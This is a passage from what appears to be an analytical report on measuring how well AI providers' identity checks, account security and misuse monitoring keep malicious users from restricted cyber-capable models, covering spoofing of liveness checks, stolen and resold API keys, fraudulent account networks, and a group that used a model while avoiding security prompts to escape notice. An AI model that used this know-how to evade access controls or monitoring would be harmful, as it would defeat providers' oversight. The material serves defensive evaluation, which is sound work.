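Face matching did better than document checking in the 2025 trial. Ten of 16 systems met all of DHS's thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

Testers usually estimate the false match rate by comparing selfies with other people's documents, paired at random, but criminals don't choose their victims at random. When DHS compared people of similar demographics, the median system's false match rate rose elevenfold, after a tenfold rise in its first round of tests. Only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate to an acceptable level. Shufti, one of the best performers, reported a false match rate below 0.01% in general and 0.02% for similar people (50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons).

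A limit on false matches therefore needs to state which impostors it covers. NIST tightened the permitted rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while drafting its current guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. If a system just meets the newer limit with random impostors, and its false match rate rises elevenfold for similar-looking ones, as the median system's does, it falsely matches about one similar-looking impostor in 900, which is slightly worse than the older limit.

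Liveness checks varied much more. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only four of the 18 systems in the 2025 trial met DHS's threshold for detecting attacks. Identy's system stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users. Paravision's missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. In the earlier trial, the median system missed 2% of attacks that used screens and printouts, while the worst missed 88%. A provider that reports only that it has a liveness check has therefore disclosed very little about how many impostors the check stops.

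### What a result of zero can show

An evaluator may submit many false applications and find that the provider accepts none. This doesn't prove that the false accept rate is zero, because a provider that makes few mistakes could have made none in that sample by luck. If the true rate is *f* and the applications are independent, the probability of no accepts in *n* applications is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this probability falls to 5%:

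*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 applications and no accepts, the upper bound is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) include a table for applying it to false accept rates. It shows how quickly the necessary sample grows:

| To show that the false accept rate is below | Applications needed, with no accepts |
|---|---|
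| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even a few acceptances raise the upper bound considerably, to about 1.6% if the provider accepts one of the 300 applications and 2.6% if it accepts three. The evaluator must fix the number of applications in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the bound too low.

Applications that share a forged document or a tester aren't independent. If the evaluator submits 30 documents ten times each and the check always gives the same answer to the same document, the sample contains only 30 independent results. With no accepts, the upper bound on the false acceptance rate is then 9.5%. Splitting 300 applications equally among forged, stolen and borrowed identities also weakens the result, because with no accepts the upper bound for each group of 100 is 3%.

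Three vendors have published results that look much stronger, all on IDNet, a dataset that researchers created with DHS support to give the industry a common test. It covers 20 document types from ten US states and ten European countries. Entrust's *Detecting fraud in the age of AI* (2025) claims a false accept rate of 0.0% on 835,834 synthetic documents from the dataset. Microblink (2025) reports no false accepts on 83,652 IDNet images, and Veriff (2026) reports that its system flagged all of the nearly 30,000 images it checked.

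If Entrust's 0.0% means that no forged documents were accepted, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the false acceptance rate of less than four in a million. But the figure is given to one decimal place, so it could also mean that about 400 were accepted. The bound applies only to documents like those in IDNet, which according to Entrust contains just three forgery techniques and a combination of them. Entrust's laboratory has reproduced more than 100 kinds of attack, and the company describes IDNet as far less representative of what its customers face.

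For estimating how the system handles a new technique, the effective sample size is closer to four, the number of techniques tested, than to 835,834, the number of documents. Even if researchers had picked the four at random from everything criminals use, which they didn't, zero failures in four would leave an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate across techniques. The large number of documents makes the estimate for the tested techniques more precise, but adds almost nothing about untested ones.

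Microblink's system accepted none of 83,652 IDNet images, which implies an upper bound of about 0.004% on its false acceptance rate. In the DHS trial, it accepted 0.88% of the fraudulent documents, roughly 250 times that bound. The two tests may have used different versions or settings of the system, and Microblink used all its available fraud checks on IDNet. Differences between the documents probably matter too. *IDSPACE* (2026), a paper on generating test documents, warns that a mismatch between synthetic and real documents can mislead fraud detectors and make evaluations unreliable.

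A rejected image also doesn't show that the system spotted a forgery. Microblink acknowledges that it flagged some IDNet samples for other problems, such as missing fields and excessive cropping. Microblink points out in *How AI Deepfakes Are Forcing a Rethink of Identity Verification Standards* that anyone can detect every fake by choosing the strictest setting, but that this would also turn away good customers. It used its default setting, at which it expects to reject 2.33% of genuine documents. It couldn't check that figure on IDNet because the dataset contains none.

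### Undercover applications

An undercover test includes the people who decide whether an applicant should have access, whom laboratory tests leave out. Without warning the staff who process applications, the evaluator submits some that the provider should refuse and counts the approvals. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman have run field experiments of this kind on banks and on firms that set up shell companies. Their method is more useful here than their error rates, because an AI provider asks its customers for different evidence.

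For an AI provider, the evaluator would first agree with a few senior staff on a written rule for which applications deserve refusal. Otherwise the two sides could argue afterwards about whether an approval was a mistake. The evaluator would then prepare applications for each failure:

- **False identities.** Forging an ID is a crime, so the evaluator needs specimens from a body with the authority to make or hold them, as DHS had in its trials.
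- **Stolen identities.** Volunteers agree to let testers apply in their names, and the testers try to pass the face check themselves.
- **Lent identities.** Volunteers pass the check in person and hand the account to a tester.
- **Malicious aims.** Testers apply under their own names with a background that should lead to refusal under the written rule, such as a client reference that the client won't confirm.

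Submitting legitimate applications at the same time would let the evaluator measure false rejects and see whether reviewers can tell the two groups apart. If a provider approves 5% of the bad applications and only 6% of the good ones, its low false acceptance rate comes from rejecting almost everyone. The evaluator can also test one piece of evidence by sending pairs of applications that differ only in that respect. If reviewers approve 90 of 100 applicants with a genuine reference and 85 of 100 with a false one, whether the reference is genuine has little effect on their decisions.

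The evaluator chooses how many applications of each kind to send, and that mix won't match the real one. To estimate the overall false accept rate, the evaluator has to weight the results:

*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + *w*₄*f*₄,

where each *w* is one kind's share of real malicious applications and each *f* is the false accept rate for that kind. In the earlier example with 100 malicious applicants, the four rates were 5%, 10%, 100% and 100%, and the overall rate was 44%. If 80% of the applicants used forged documents, 10% stolen identities, 5% borrowed ones and 5% their own names, the same checks would have a false accept rate of 15%. Nobody outside a provider knows these shares, and the provider sees mainly the attempts it catches. It therefore seems better to publish the four rates separately.

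Undercover tests have other weaknesses. A tester pretending to have malicious aims may behave differently from a real criminal, who may also have spent months building a convincing history. Staff may recognise the test applications if many arrive at once. The evaluator can spread them over several months, but if the provider changes its checks in that time, the result will cover a mixture of old and new checks.

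### Re-checking approved accounts

An evaluator can also take a random sample of the accounts a provider has approved and verify the holders again by stricter means. These could include a live interview, a call to the employer on a number from a public registry and a direct request to a client for confirmation. The second check has to use different evidence from the first, because another scan of the same documents would probably lead to the same mistakes.

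This method covers real applicants instead of testers, but it measures the share of approved accounts that are bad. To calculate the false accept rate, the evaluator also needs the number of bad applications the provider refused. If *B* is the number of bad applications approved and *R* the number refused, the false accept rate is *B*/(*B* + *R*). The evaluator can estimate *R* from a second random sample, drawn from refused applicants.

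In the first section's example, ten of the 9,415 approved applicants were malicious, and the provider refused another 90 malicious applicants. An evaluator who re-checked 300 random accounts would probably find none of the ten. By the rule of three, that result would show only that fewer than about 1% of the approved accounts, or some 94, were malicious. Given the 90 refusals, the false accept rate could then be as high as 51%, when the true rate was 10%. The evaluator would need to re-check about 2,400 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

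People who don't respond are a further problem, because a malicious account holder has good reason to ignore an interview invitation. Suppose 270 of the 300 pass and the other 30 never reply. Some may have changed jobs or lost interest. The share of bad accounts in the sample could be as low as zero or as high as 10%, and the evaluator should report both figures. Requiring people to take part to keep their access would reduce the uncertainty, but it would also burden legitimate users.

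Re-checking is best at finding false identities. Someone who has lent their identity can pass the repeat interview as they passed the original check, unless the interviewer also asks about recent work on the account. A person with malicious aims who uses their own identity can pass every re-check.

OpenAI did something like a re-check in August, when it made some Blue users apply again after a verification fault. The share who passed would roughly indicate how many had been legitimate all along, but outsiders can't calculate that share without knowing how many accounts the fault affected.

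### Do criminals already defeat bank-grade checks?

Some security specialists think identity checks on AI access are bound to fail because criminals already get past those at banks. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) describes a conference talk by Eric Huber of TD Bank, who said criminals can buy the tools they need for less than $300. He showed a video in which software defeated a cryptocurrency exchange's liveness check in five minutes. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, a blog post that promotes the security company Hudson Rock, argues that the criminal services built to beat exchanges' checks will also beat those at AI companies.

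The video is evidence that the attack can work, but neither source gives a success rate, which is needed to estimate the cost of an approved account. If each attempt costs $300, an approved account costs $600 on average when half of attempts succeed and $30,000 when one in 100 does. The higher figure is more than the entire budget of the novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. The real cost would be lower, because a criminal can reuse some of the equipment, and a well-funded group could afford either amount.

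The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) evaluated 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools that replace a phone's or computer's camera feed. Only five of the face-swapping tools worked in real time, and three of those could send their output into a live check. Most of the camera tools seemed unable to reliably defeat modern checks that used unpredictable prompts and tested the device's integrity.

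The Forum's findings on face-swapping tools give some reason to doubt that bypassing a good identity check is routine, but the evidence is weak. The Forum relied on the tools' websites and documentation and didn't test the tools. It collected them between July 2024 and April 2025, so newer tools may be considerably better. It also warned that a few of the tools already threatened remote identity checks.

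Data on the volume of fraud would help measure false acceptance, but vendors tend not to publish the kind needed. For example, Entrust links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts, but this covers only the attempts it knows about and doesn't show how many succeeded. A rise in the figure could mean that more criminals are trying, that fewer are getting through unnoticed, or both.

This evidence makes it unreasonable to assume a false accept rate near zero for skilled criminals, but it doesn't support the claim that the checks stop almost nobody. The DHS trials, in which the two named systems accepted 0.88% and 13.79% of fraudulent documents, are a better starting point than either assumption. A criminal who passes the identity check must still meet the provider's other requirements, which are much more demanding for Anthropic's Red Team Access than for Defense Access.

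### Legitimate people who are refused

The largest test of false rejects covered here comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and services for the US government. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 people tried five commercial products, photographing an ID card and taking a selfie for each. The volunteers did this on their own, not in a laboratory (GSA, *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*), so the results reflect poor lighting, old phones and blurred photos.

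Four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of participants, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One of the four rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain. The product with the lowest error rate showed no such difference for any group.

The figures could be too high for a real programme, because participants didn't learn whether a product had rejected them and so couldn't try again with a better photo. They could also be too low, because Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway through, some of them for technical reasons. The study didn't measure false accepts, so it doesn't show whether the product that rejected the fewest people was also the most secure.

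Howard and colleagues found that lighting and the way a photo is taken affect how often liveness systems reject genuine users. They tested nine commercial systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users, on photos of 634 volunteers. In office lighting with staff helping, seven of the nine kept false rejects below 3% on all three phones. When volunteers took the photos themselves with an automatic app, four did. In low light, only one did, and another system went from rejecting nobody to rejecting 66% of people on one phone. A provider that relied on the vendors' 1% target would greatly underestimate how often some of its genuine applicants are rejected.

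False rejects also make a refusal weaker evidence that someone is malicious. If the provider in the first section's example had the 10.5% false reject rate of the best product in GSA's study, it would refuse about 1,040 legitimate people instead of 495, and the share of refused people who are malicious would fall from about 15% to 8%.

Independent security researchers can fail an identity check for reasons unrelated to their photos, such as having no employer to vouch for them, no registered business and no clients willing to sign a reference. Others can't begin the check because they lack a current photo ID. The false reject rate omits researchers who never apply and individuals whom a provider's rules exclude from a tier. Both groups can end up with a model that refuses much of their work, just as wrongly rejected applicants can.

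Sponsorship could help some independent researchers. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor them, vetting them and taking responsibility for their use. The proposal sees little reason for people with no affiliation to use the most dangerous biological tools, partly because testing a biological design requires a laboratory. That argument is much weaker in cybersecurity, where someone can find and report a serious flaw from a laptop at home. Feldman and colleagues also suggest treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which would count against researchers who simply lack connections.

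To measure false rejects, a provider or auditor could recruit people already known to be legitimate and ask them to apply. With 400 volunteers and a refusal rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. For a subgroup of 50 independent researchers, it is about eight points. A study therefore has to recruit heavily from the groups most likely to be wrongly refused. GSA set its target of 4,000 participants for a similar reason.

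Data on appeals is easier to collect but reveals only some wrongful refusals. If a provider refuses 500 people, 100 appeal and 60 win, it has wrongly refused at least 60. The 400 who didn't appeal may include many more, and people with little time or poor English are probably less likely to appeal.

It is unclear whether any AI provider has published false accept or false reject rates for its own applicants. The identity vendor's rates can't replace them, because the provider decides who is eligible, judges the evidence of security work and makes the final decision.

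## Stolen, shared and resold accounts

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but other people may use it later. Even if a provider approved only legitimate applicants, malicious actors could steal a verified researcher's login, buy access from a reseller or get in through a contractor.

Someone who takes over an approved account gets the looser safeguards its owner received for passing the checks, along with the account's history of security work. A thief using a penetration tester's account may be harder to notice than a criminal with a new account, because penetration testers routinely develop exploits.

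### Which controls work on which route

| How someone else gets in | Controls that help | Controls that make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Passkeys | Short-lived API keys, supplier audits |
| Stolen session | Device binding, short sessions | Passkeys |
| Leaked API key | Short-lived keys, approved network addresses | Passkeys |
| Willing sharing | Device binding, in part | Passkeys, short-lived keys |
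| Commercial resale | Monitoring that links accounts, checks on approved partners | Passkeys, device binding, short-lived keys |
| Access through a supplier | Supplier audits, limits on what the supplier's staff can reach | Login rules for customers |

A passkey protects only the sign-in. The provider then gives the user's browser a session token, so the user doesn't have to sign in again for every request. Malware can copy the token, and whoever holds the copy can use the account without signing in. Device binding ties the session to a secret that stays on the owner's machine, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere, but this doesn't help if the attacker controls that machine.

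API keys also bypass the login page, because software sends the key instead of signing in. If a key is stolen, a short lifetime limits how long the thief can use it, and a list of approved network addresses can make it useless outside the customer's network.

Sharing and resale are harder to prevent than theft because the account holder cooperates. An owner can sign in with a hardware key and then hand over the laptop, or share each new API key. A reseller forwards its customers' requests through its own accounts and servers. Its credentials are valid and never leave its machines, so passkeys and device binding don't stop those customers from using the model.

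Account compromise means that someone uses a legitimate customer's access without the customer's authorisation, for example through a stolen login, a stolen session or a leaked key. Sharing and resale don't count, because the account holder agreed to them. A provider should report them separately from compromise, since better login security will do little to stop customers who choose to share or sell their access.

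### Measures of account compromise

The basic measure is a rate:

**compromises per 10,000 account-months = 10,000 × new compromises ÷ account-months observed.**

Suppose a provider follows 20,000 approved accounts for six months, or 120,000 account-months, and finds 18 compromises. The rate is 1.5 per 10,000 account-months, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.4. Dividing by account-months instead of accounts matters when a programme is growing, because thieves have had little time to attack recently approved accounts. API keys need a separate rate per 10,000 key-months, since one organisation may have hundreds of keys.

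If the provider finds no compromises in 120,000 account-months, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.25 compromises per 10,000 account-months. That bound holds only if the provider notices every compromise. If it notices only half, the bound doubles to 0.5.

Dwell time determines how much use the attacker gets from each compromise. The effective-access formula uses the mean, which can be far from the median. If thieves keep nine accounts for two days each and a tenth for 200 days, the median is two days and the mean is about 22. If a compromise is still going on when the study ends, the evaluator knows only its minimum dwell time. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial, can include such cases without treating that minimum as the final dwell time.

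An evaluator also needs the share of malicious use that comes through other people's accounts. In the earlier worked example, stolen and resold access made up 300 of 585 unblocked account-days, or 51%. When the provider halved its false accept rate, the total fell to 446 and the share rose to 67%, although stolen and resold access stayed at 300 account-days. The share helps in deciding which route to work on next, but a rise doesn't mean account security has got worse.

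Account recovery needs its own test, because an impostor can get around a strong login by convincing the provider that they are the account's owner and have lost their credentials. Testers can try to recover the accounts of consenting volunteers, while the evaluator records how often they succeed. The volunteers should also go through recovery themselves, to measure how often it locks out real owners.

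### Google's study of login challenges

The best field data on login protection comes from ordinary Google and Microsoft accounts. When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google presents a challenge, such as a request for a code from the owner's phone. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often each kind of challenge stopped hijackers, using data on more than 350,000 attempts to take over Google accounts between February and May 2018.

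The researchers needed a sample of attacks that didn't depend on Google's risk detection. For phishing, they started with 400,000 accounts whose valid passwords criminals had stolen, and searched the sign-in records for groups of logins that seemed to come from one attacker. They found 81,450 probable hijacking attempts, in which Google presented 50,867 challenges. They checked 100 of these attempts by hand, and all were real. They also sampled 300,000 challenges to automated bots and 453 challenges to attackers who had targeted 214 particular people. The bot sample relied on one of Google's detection systems, so it may leave out the bots that are best at imitating people.

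| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 attacks |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Question about the last sign-in location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

People who want a verified cyber account probably most resemble targeted attackers, since few accounts have the access they need. Targeted attackers can try more than once. If a text-message code stops 76% of attempts, an attacker with three independent tries gets in 56% of the time. In the study, successful targeted attacks involved between one and nine challenges. According to Google's *New research* (2019), a company summary of the study, hack-for-hire groups charged about $750 per account and kept trying for a month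 or more.

The perfect results for security keys are based on few cases. The margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points, and the sample contained only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. Google also says that nobody who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but doesn't say how many such users there were. The main reason for confidence is that a security key checks the address of the site requesting a login, so it won't give a fake page anything that works on the real one.

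Success rates per challenge also overstate how well a whole population of accounts is protected. Doerfler and colleagues found that Google's defences stopped about 92% of hijackings that began with phishing, a figure that includes accounts that were never challenged and accounts that were challenged several times. An AI provider should report this kind of account-level figure, because an attacker may need only one customer with a weak login.

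The study also covered an account-recovery challenge that asked for a code Google had sent to any email address the person chose. Phishers passed it 39% of the time, compared with 19% for legitimate users on familiar devices or networks. Most of the legitimate users who failed had skipped the challenge or given up. The groups weren't matched, and Google often required further challenges before restoring an account, but the result shows that a recovery step can stop a larger share of owners than of thieves. OpenAI has turned off email and text-message recovery for Daybreak users, which makes it harder for impostors to get in but probably causes more owners to lose their accounts.

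### Microsoft's study of multi-factor authentication

Google's study measured what happened once an attack was under way. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many accounts attackers took over in a whole population of accounts, those of businesses and institutions that used Microsoft's sign-in service between April and September 2022. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as an approval in a phone app.

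Microsoft couldn't count every compromise because customers often change their password without telling anyone, so the researchers used the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many people inject drugs. Specialists first reviewed a set of suspicious accounts by hand and counted the compromised ones (*N*). The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate the share of the population that this benchmark group represented (*π*). The estimated total number of compromises is roughly *N*/*π*.

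For accounts with MFA, the reviewers found 1,525 compromises and *π* was about 2.6%, which gives a total of about 59,000:

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises in the benchmark | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated compromises in the population | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts compromised in five months | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |
| Compromises per 10,000 account-months | 0.16 | 20 |

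The last row converts Meyer and colleagues' results into the rate defined above. They estimate that MFA reduces the risk of compromise by 99.22%. At these rates, the 9,415 approved accounts in the first section's example would suffer about two compromises a year with MFA and about 228 without it, compared with ten false accepts. Account theft could therefore let in far more malicious actors than mistakes in the identity check if login security is weak. An AI provider's compromise rates could be much higher than Microsoft's, because thieves have more reason to attack an account with cyber access than an average office account.

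Organisations that require MFA probably also differ from others in their staff training and software updates, so some of the 99.22% may be due to those other precautions. Meyer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by examining a separate sample of 7,861 MFA accounts on which attackers had tried to use a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time and approvals in Microsoft's phone app 0.97%.

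Neither study separately measures the theft of sessions that users have already opened. Doerfler and colleagues looked at sign-ins, but a thief with a copied session token doesn't have to sign in. Some of the compromises in Microsoft's study may have involved stolen sessions, but the study doesn't count them separately. Its estimate also starts from accounts with suspicious activity, so it may miss thieves who behave like the owner. To measure session theft, an AI provider could record each use of a session from a new device or network and investigate a random sample of those uses.

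The studies' data is also old. *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that attackers now use AI agents to steal credentials. The studies' methods are still useful, but their rates may be poor forecasts for a provider.

### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to roughly 50 organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since launch day. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

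One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where Anthropic had put the model. Reports differ on which credentials the group used. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the access to the member's own login, while Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) describes accounts and API keys that authorised contractors shared.

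Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment. Identity checks and passkeys for Glasswing customers would have made no difference, because the group didn't come in as a customer.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that members avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If that is right, the incident added nothing to effective access, which counts only harmful use. But it lasted at least 14 days, if the reported dates are correct, and a group with other aims could have gained access the same way. Monitoring only for dangerous requests would have missed this group. A provider should therefore record unauthorised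 account-days as well as harmful ones.

The dwell time was at least fourteen days, because the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how long the access continued or how far it extended.

The case doesn't give a compromise rate, because it is a single incident that became public when someone talked to a journalist. A more secretive group might never have been counted. The number of Glasswing partners would also be the wrong denominator. Calculating a rate would require the number of contractors' staff who could reach Anthropic's systems and how long each had access, and Anthropic hasn't published either.

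David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Small individual risks do add up at that scale. If each of 5,000 people had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking access in a given month, the probability of at least one leak that month would be 39%. But this group got in through an Anthropic contractor, so the incident doesn't confirm his explanation. Lindner also concluded that China must already have access. That may be true, but the fact that a hobbyist group got in with an insider's help is weak evidence for it.

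Supplier audits are the most relevant control. An auditor could compare the people at each supplier who need a model with the people whose credentials give them access to it, and report the difference. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic promised stricter checks on infrastructure run by outside testing partners. That promise followed a different kind of failure, in which a misconfiguration let models under test reach the open internet.

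### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes account misuse on a far larger scale than the small Mythos group's. Anthropic says that three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says they did this for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accused them of copying its model, not of hacking, so the figures don't measure access for cyberattacks.

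Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Dwell time, or how long an account lasts before it is banned, doesn't show a provider how much access a network has. A network that keeps 20,000 accounts running gets 20,000 account-days of use every day, whether each account lasts a week or an hour. Faster bans reduce its access only if they outpace the replacements or make new accounts too expensive. The evaluator also has to measure how many accounts the network has open at a time.

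The number of accounts is also a poor measure of use. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts, or more than 3,000 per account. Banning one of those accounts would have removed several times as much use as banning an average one.

Anthropic found signs that connected the accounts. For example, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. A prompt could look harmless on its own but suspicious alongside tens of thousands of similar ones from hundreds of accounts. A monitoring system that examines each account separately would miss this kind of evidence. Because the accounts were linked, an evaluator also shouldn't count all 24,000 as independent failures.

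The case shows that resellers can operate at this scale, but not how common they are. Anthropic didn't publish how many accounts it examined, how long the fraudulent ones lasted or an estimate of how many fraudulent accounts it missed. Because the accounts were fraudulent from the start, they should be counted under false acceptance and resale, not in the account-compromise rate.

Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people most often exploited these pathways to set up fraudulent accounts. It didn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts came through each pathway, so the share with any special cyber access is unknown.

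### Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen keys

The clearest documented case of stolen AI credentials involves Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from paying customers to generate prohibited content, according to Security Affairs. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people that December and named four of them the following February.

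Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into three roles. Creators built the tools, providers adapted them and sold access, and users generated the content. Providers often sold access at several price levels. The group collected customer credentials exposed in public sources. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that one defendant's software also used apparently stolen Google API keys.

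The customers were mainly making sexual images of celebrities and other prohibited pictures, not attacking computers. But a service that resells a stolen key can supply hackers in the same way. Its buyers never face an identity check, even if the key's owner passed every one.

The Storm-2139 case also shows why a count of stolen keys can understate the number of people who use them. An email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a proxy with more than 3,500 users, though Microsoft hasn't confirmed the email's claims. If those users shared 50 stolen keys, the provider would record 50 compromises and might assume 50 attackers. Microsoft hasn't published the number of stolen keys or their dwell times, so outsiders can't calculate either measure.

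### How many working keys are exposed

Thieves can find many leaked credentials for AI services in public code. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found about 28.6 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. Over 1.2 million were for AI services, 81% more than the year before.

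Truffle Security scanned 224 million public code repositories for leaked credentials and found that 543,699 still worked when it tested them in July 2026 (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). The most common type was Google keys with access to the Gemini models, which made up 69,041 (13%) of the total, according to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a separate scan that found 221,303 working credentials in public datasets on Hugging Face.

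Half of the credentials in the GitHub scan had been public for more than 784 days, but the scan doesn't show how long a typical leaked key survives. Truffle Security searched a copy of GitHub from August 2025 and tested the keys almost a year later, so the results exclude any key that its owner had revoked in the meantime. If owners revoke 90 of every 100 leaked keys within a day and forget the other ten, a scan like this finds only the forgotten ones. Owners may also delay because replacing a key can require changes across several systems, as Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* (2026) explains.

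GitHub blocks uploads that contain types of credentials it recognises. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which those types reach public code. But 52% of the credentials that still worked were of types GitHub doesn't recognise, and Cybernews reports that it doesn't block Google keys by default.

None of these scans measured how many keys thieves used, or how many belonged to customers with trusted access. In Doerfler and colleagues' study, only about 20% of the accounts with stolen passwords had any new sign-in during the period. A key replaced every seven days, as Anthropic requires for Defense Access, would also have expired long before Truffle Security tested it.

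Researchers can plant bait credentials to measure how soon thieves use leaked ones. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos put bait into nearly two million prompts to AI services. The experiment identified three AI providers that attackers had breached, and thieves tested stolen Amazon cloud keys within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which has a commercial interest in the problem, but an AI provider could repeat the method with its own decoy keys, which would record each attempt to use them and give no access to a model.

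The results would help the provider decide how often customers should replace their keys. Suppose a thief needs six hours to find and try a leaked key, and leaks are equally likely at any point in the key's life. If customers replace their keys every seven days, the thief gets an average of about 3.3 days of use per leak. Replacing them daily cuts that to about seven hours, and a key that lasts only an hour expires before the thief can use it.

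## Misuse that monitoring fails to stop

A malicious actor who has an account, whether their own, a stolen one or a reseller's, still has to get harmful requests past the provider's monitoring. The share that gets through is the last term in the formula for effective access, and the worked example set it at 20% without evidence. Providers publish many figures that look like estimates of this share, but almost all come from tests, and a system can do much better or worse in a test than on real misuse.

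### Layers of monitoring

Monitoring usually has four layers: the model's own refusals, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, automated reviews of suspicious accounts, and human investigation. The last two can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows.

A later layer can catch what an earlier one missed, but within a layer, a later check often receives only what the earlier one flagged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. The probe screens all traffic and forwards only what looks related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier. If the probe forwards 95% of harmful requests and the classifier blocks 90% of those, together they block only 85.5%. Screening this way saves computing power, but an evaluator has to test the two stages together.

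### Bypass rate and miss rate

The bypass rate is the share of deliberate test attempts at harmful use that get past monitoring. The miss rate is the share of harmful use in real traffic that monitoring does not act on. They differ because testers aren't a representative sample of malicious users. Suppose novices send 90% of real harmful requests and get 2% of them past monitoring, while skilled attackers send the other 10% and get 60% past. The miss rate is about 8%, but a red team of experts could report a bypass rate of 60%.

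Testers may also know more than attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), outside testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and got immediate feedback on the classifiers' decisions, neither of which real attackers have. This extra information should raise the measured bypass rate. But testers work for weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, so testers can also miss methods that attackers later find.

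The choice of test set matters at least as much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 for safety on OpenAI's cyber evaluation using production data, but refused only 59% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests.

### Requests, sessions, campaigns and actors

Both rates also depend on what the evaluator counts. Suppose a malicious actor runs one campaign from one account, with five sessions of 20 harmful requests each. Monitoring blocks 30 of the 100 requests, all in two of the sessions, and the provider never suspends the account.

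| Unit | What counts as a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Monitoring doesn't block it | 70 of 100 missed |
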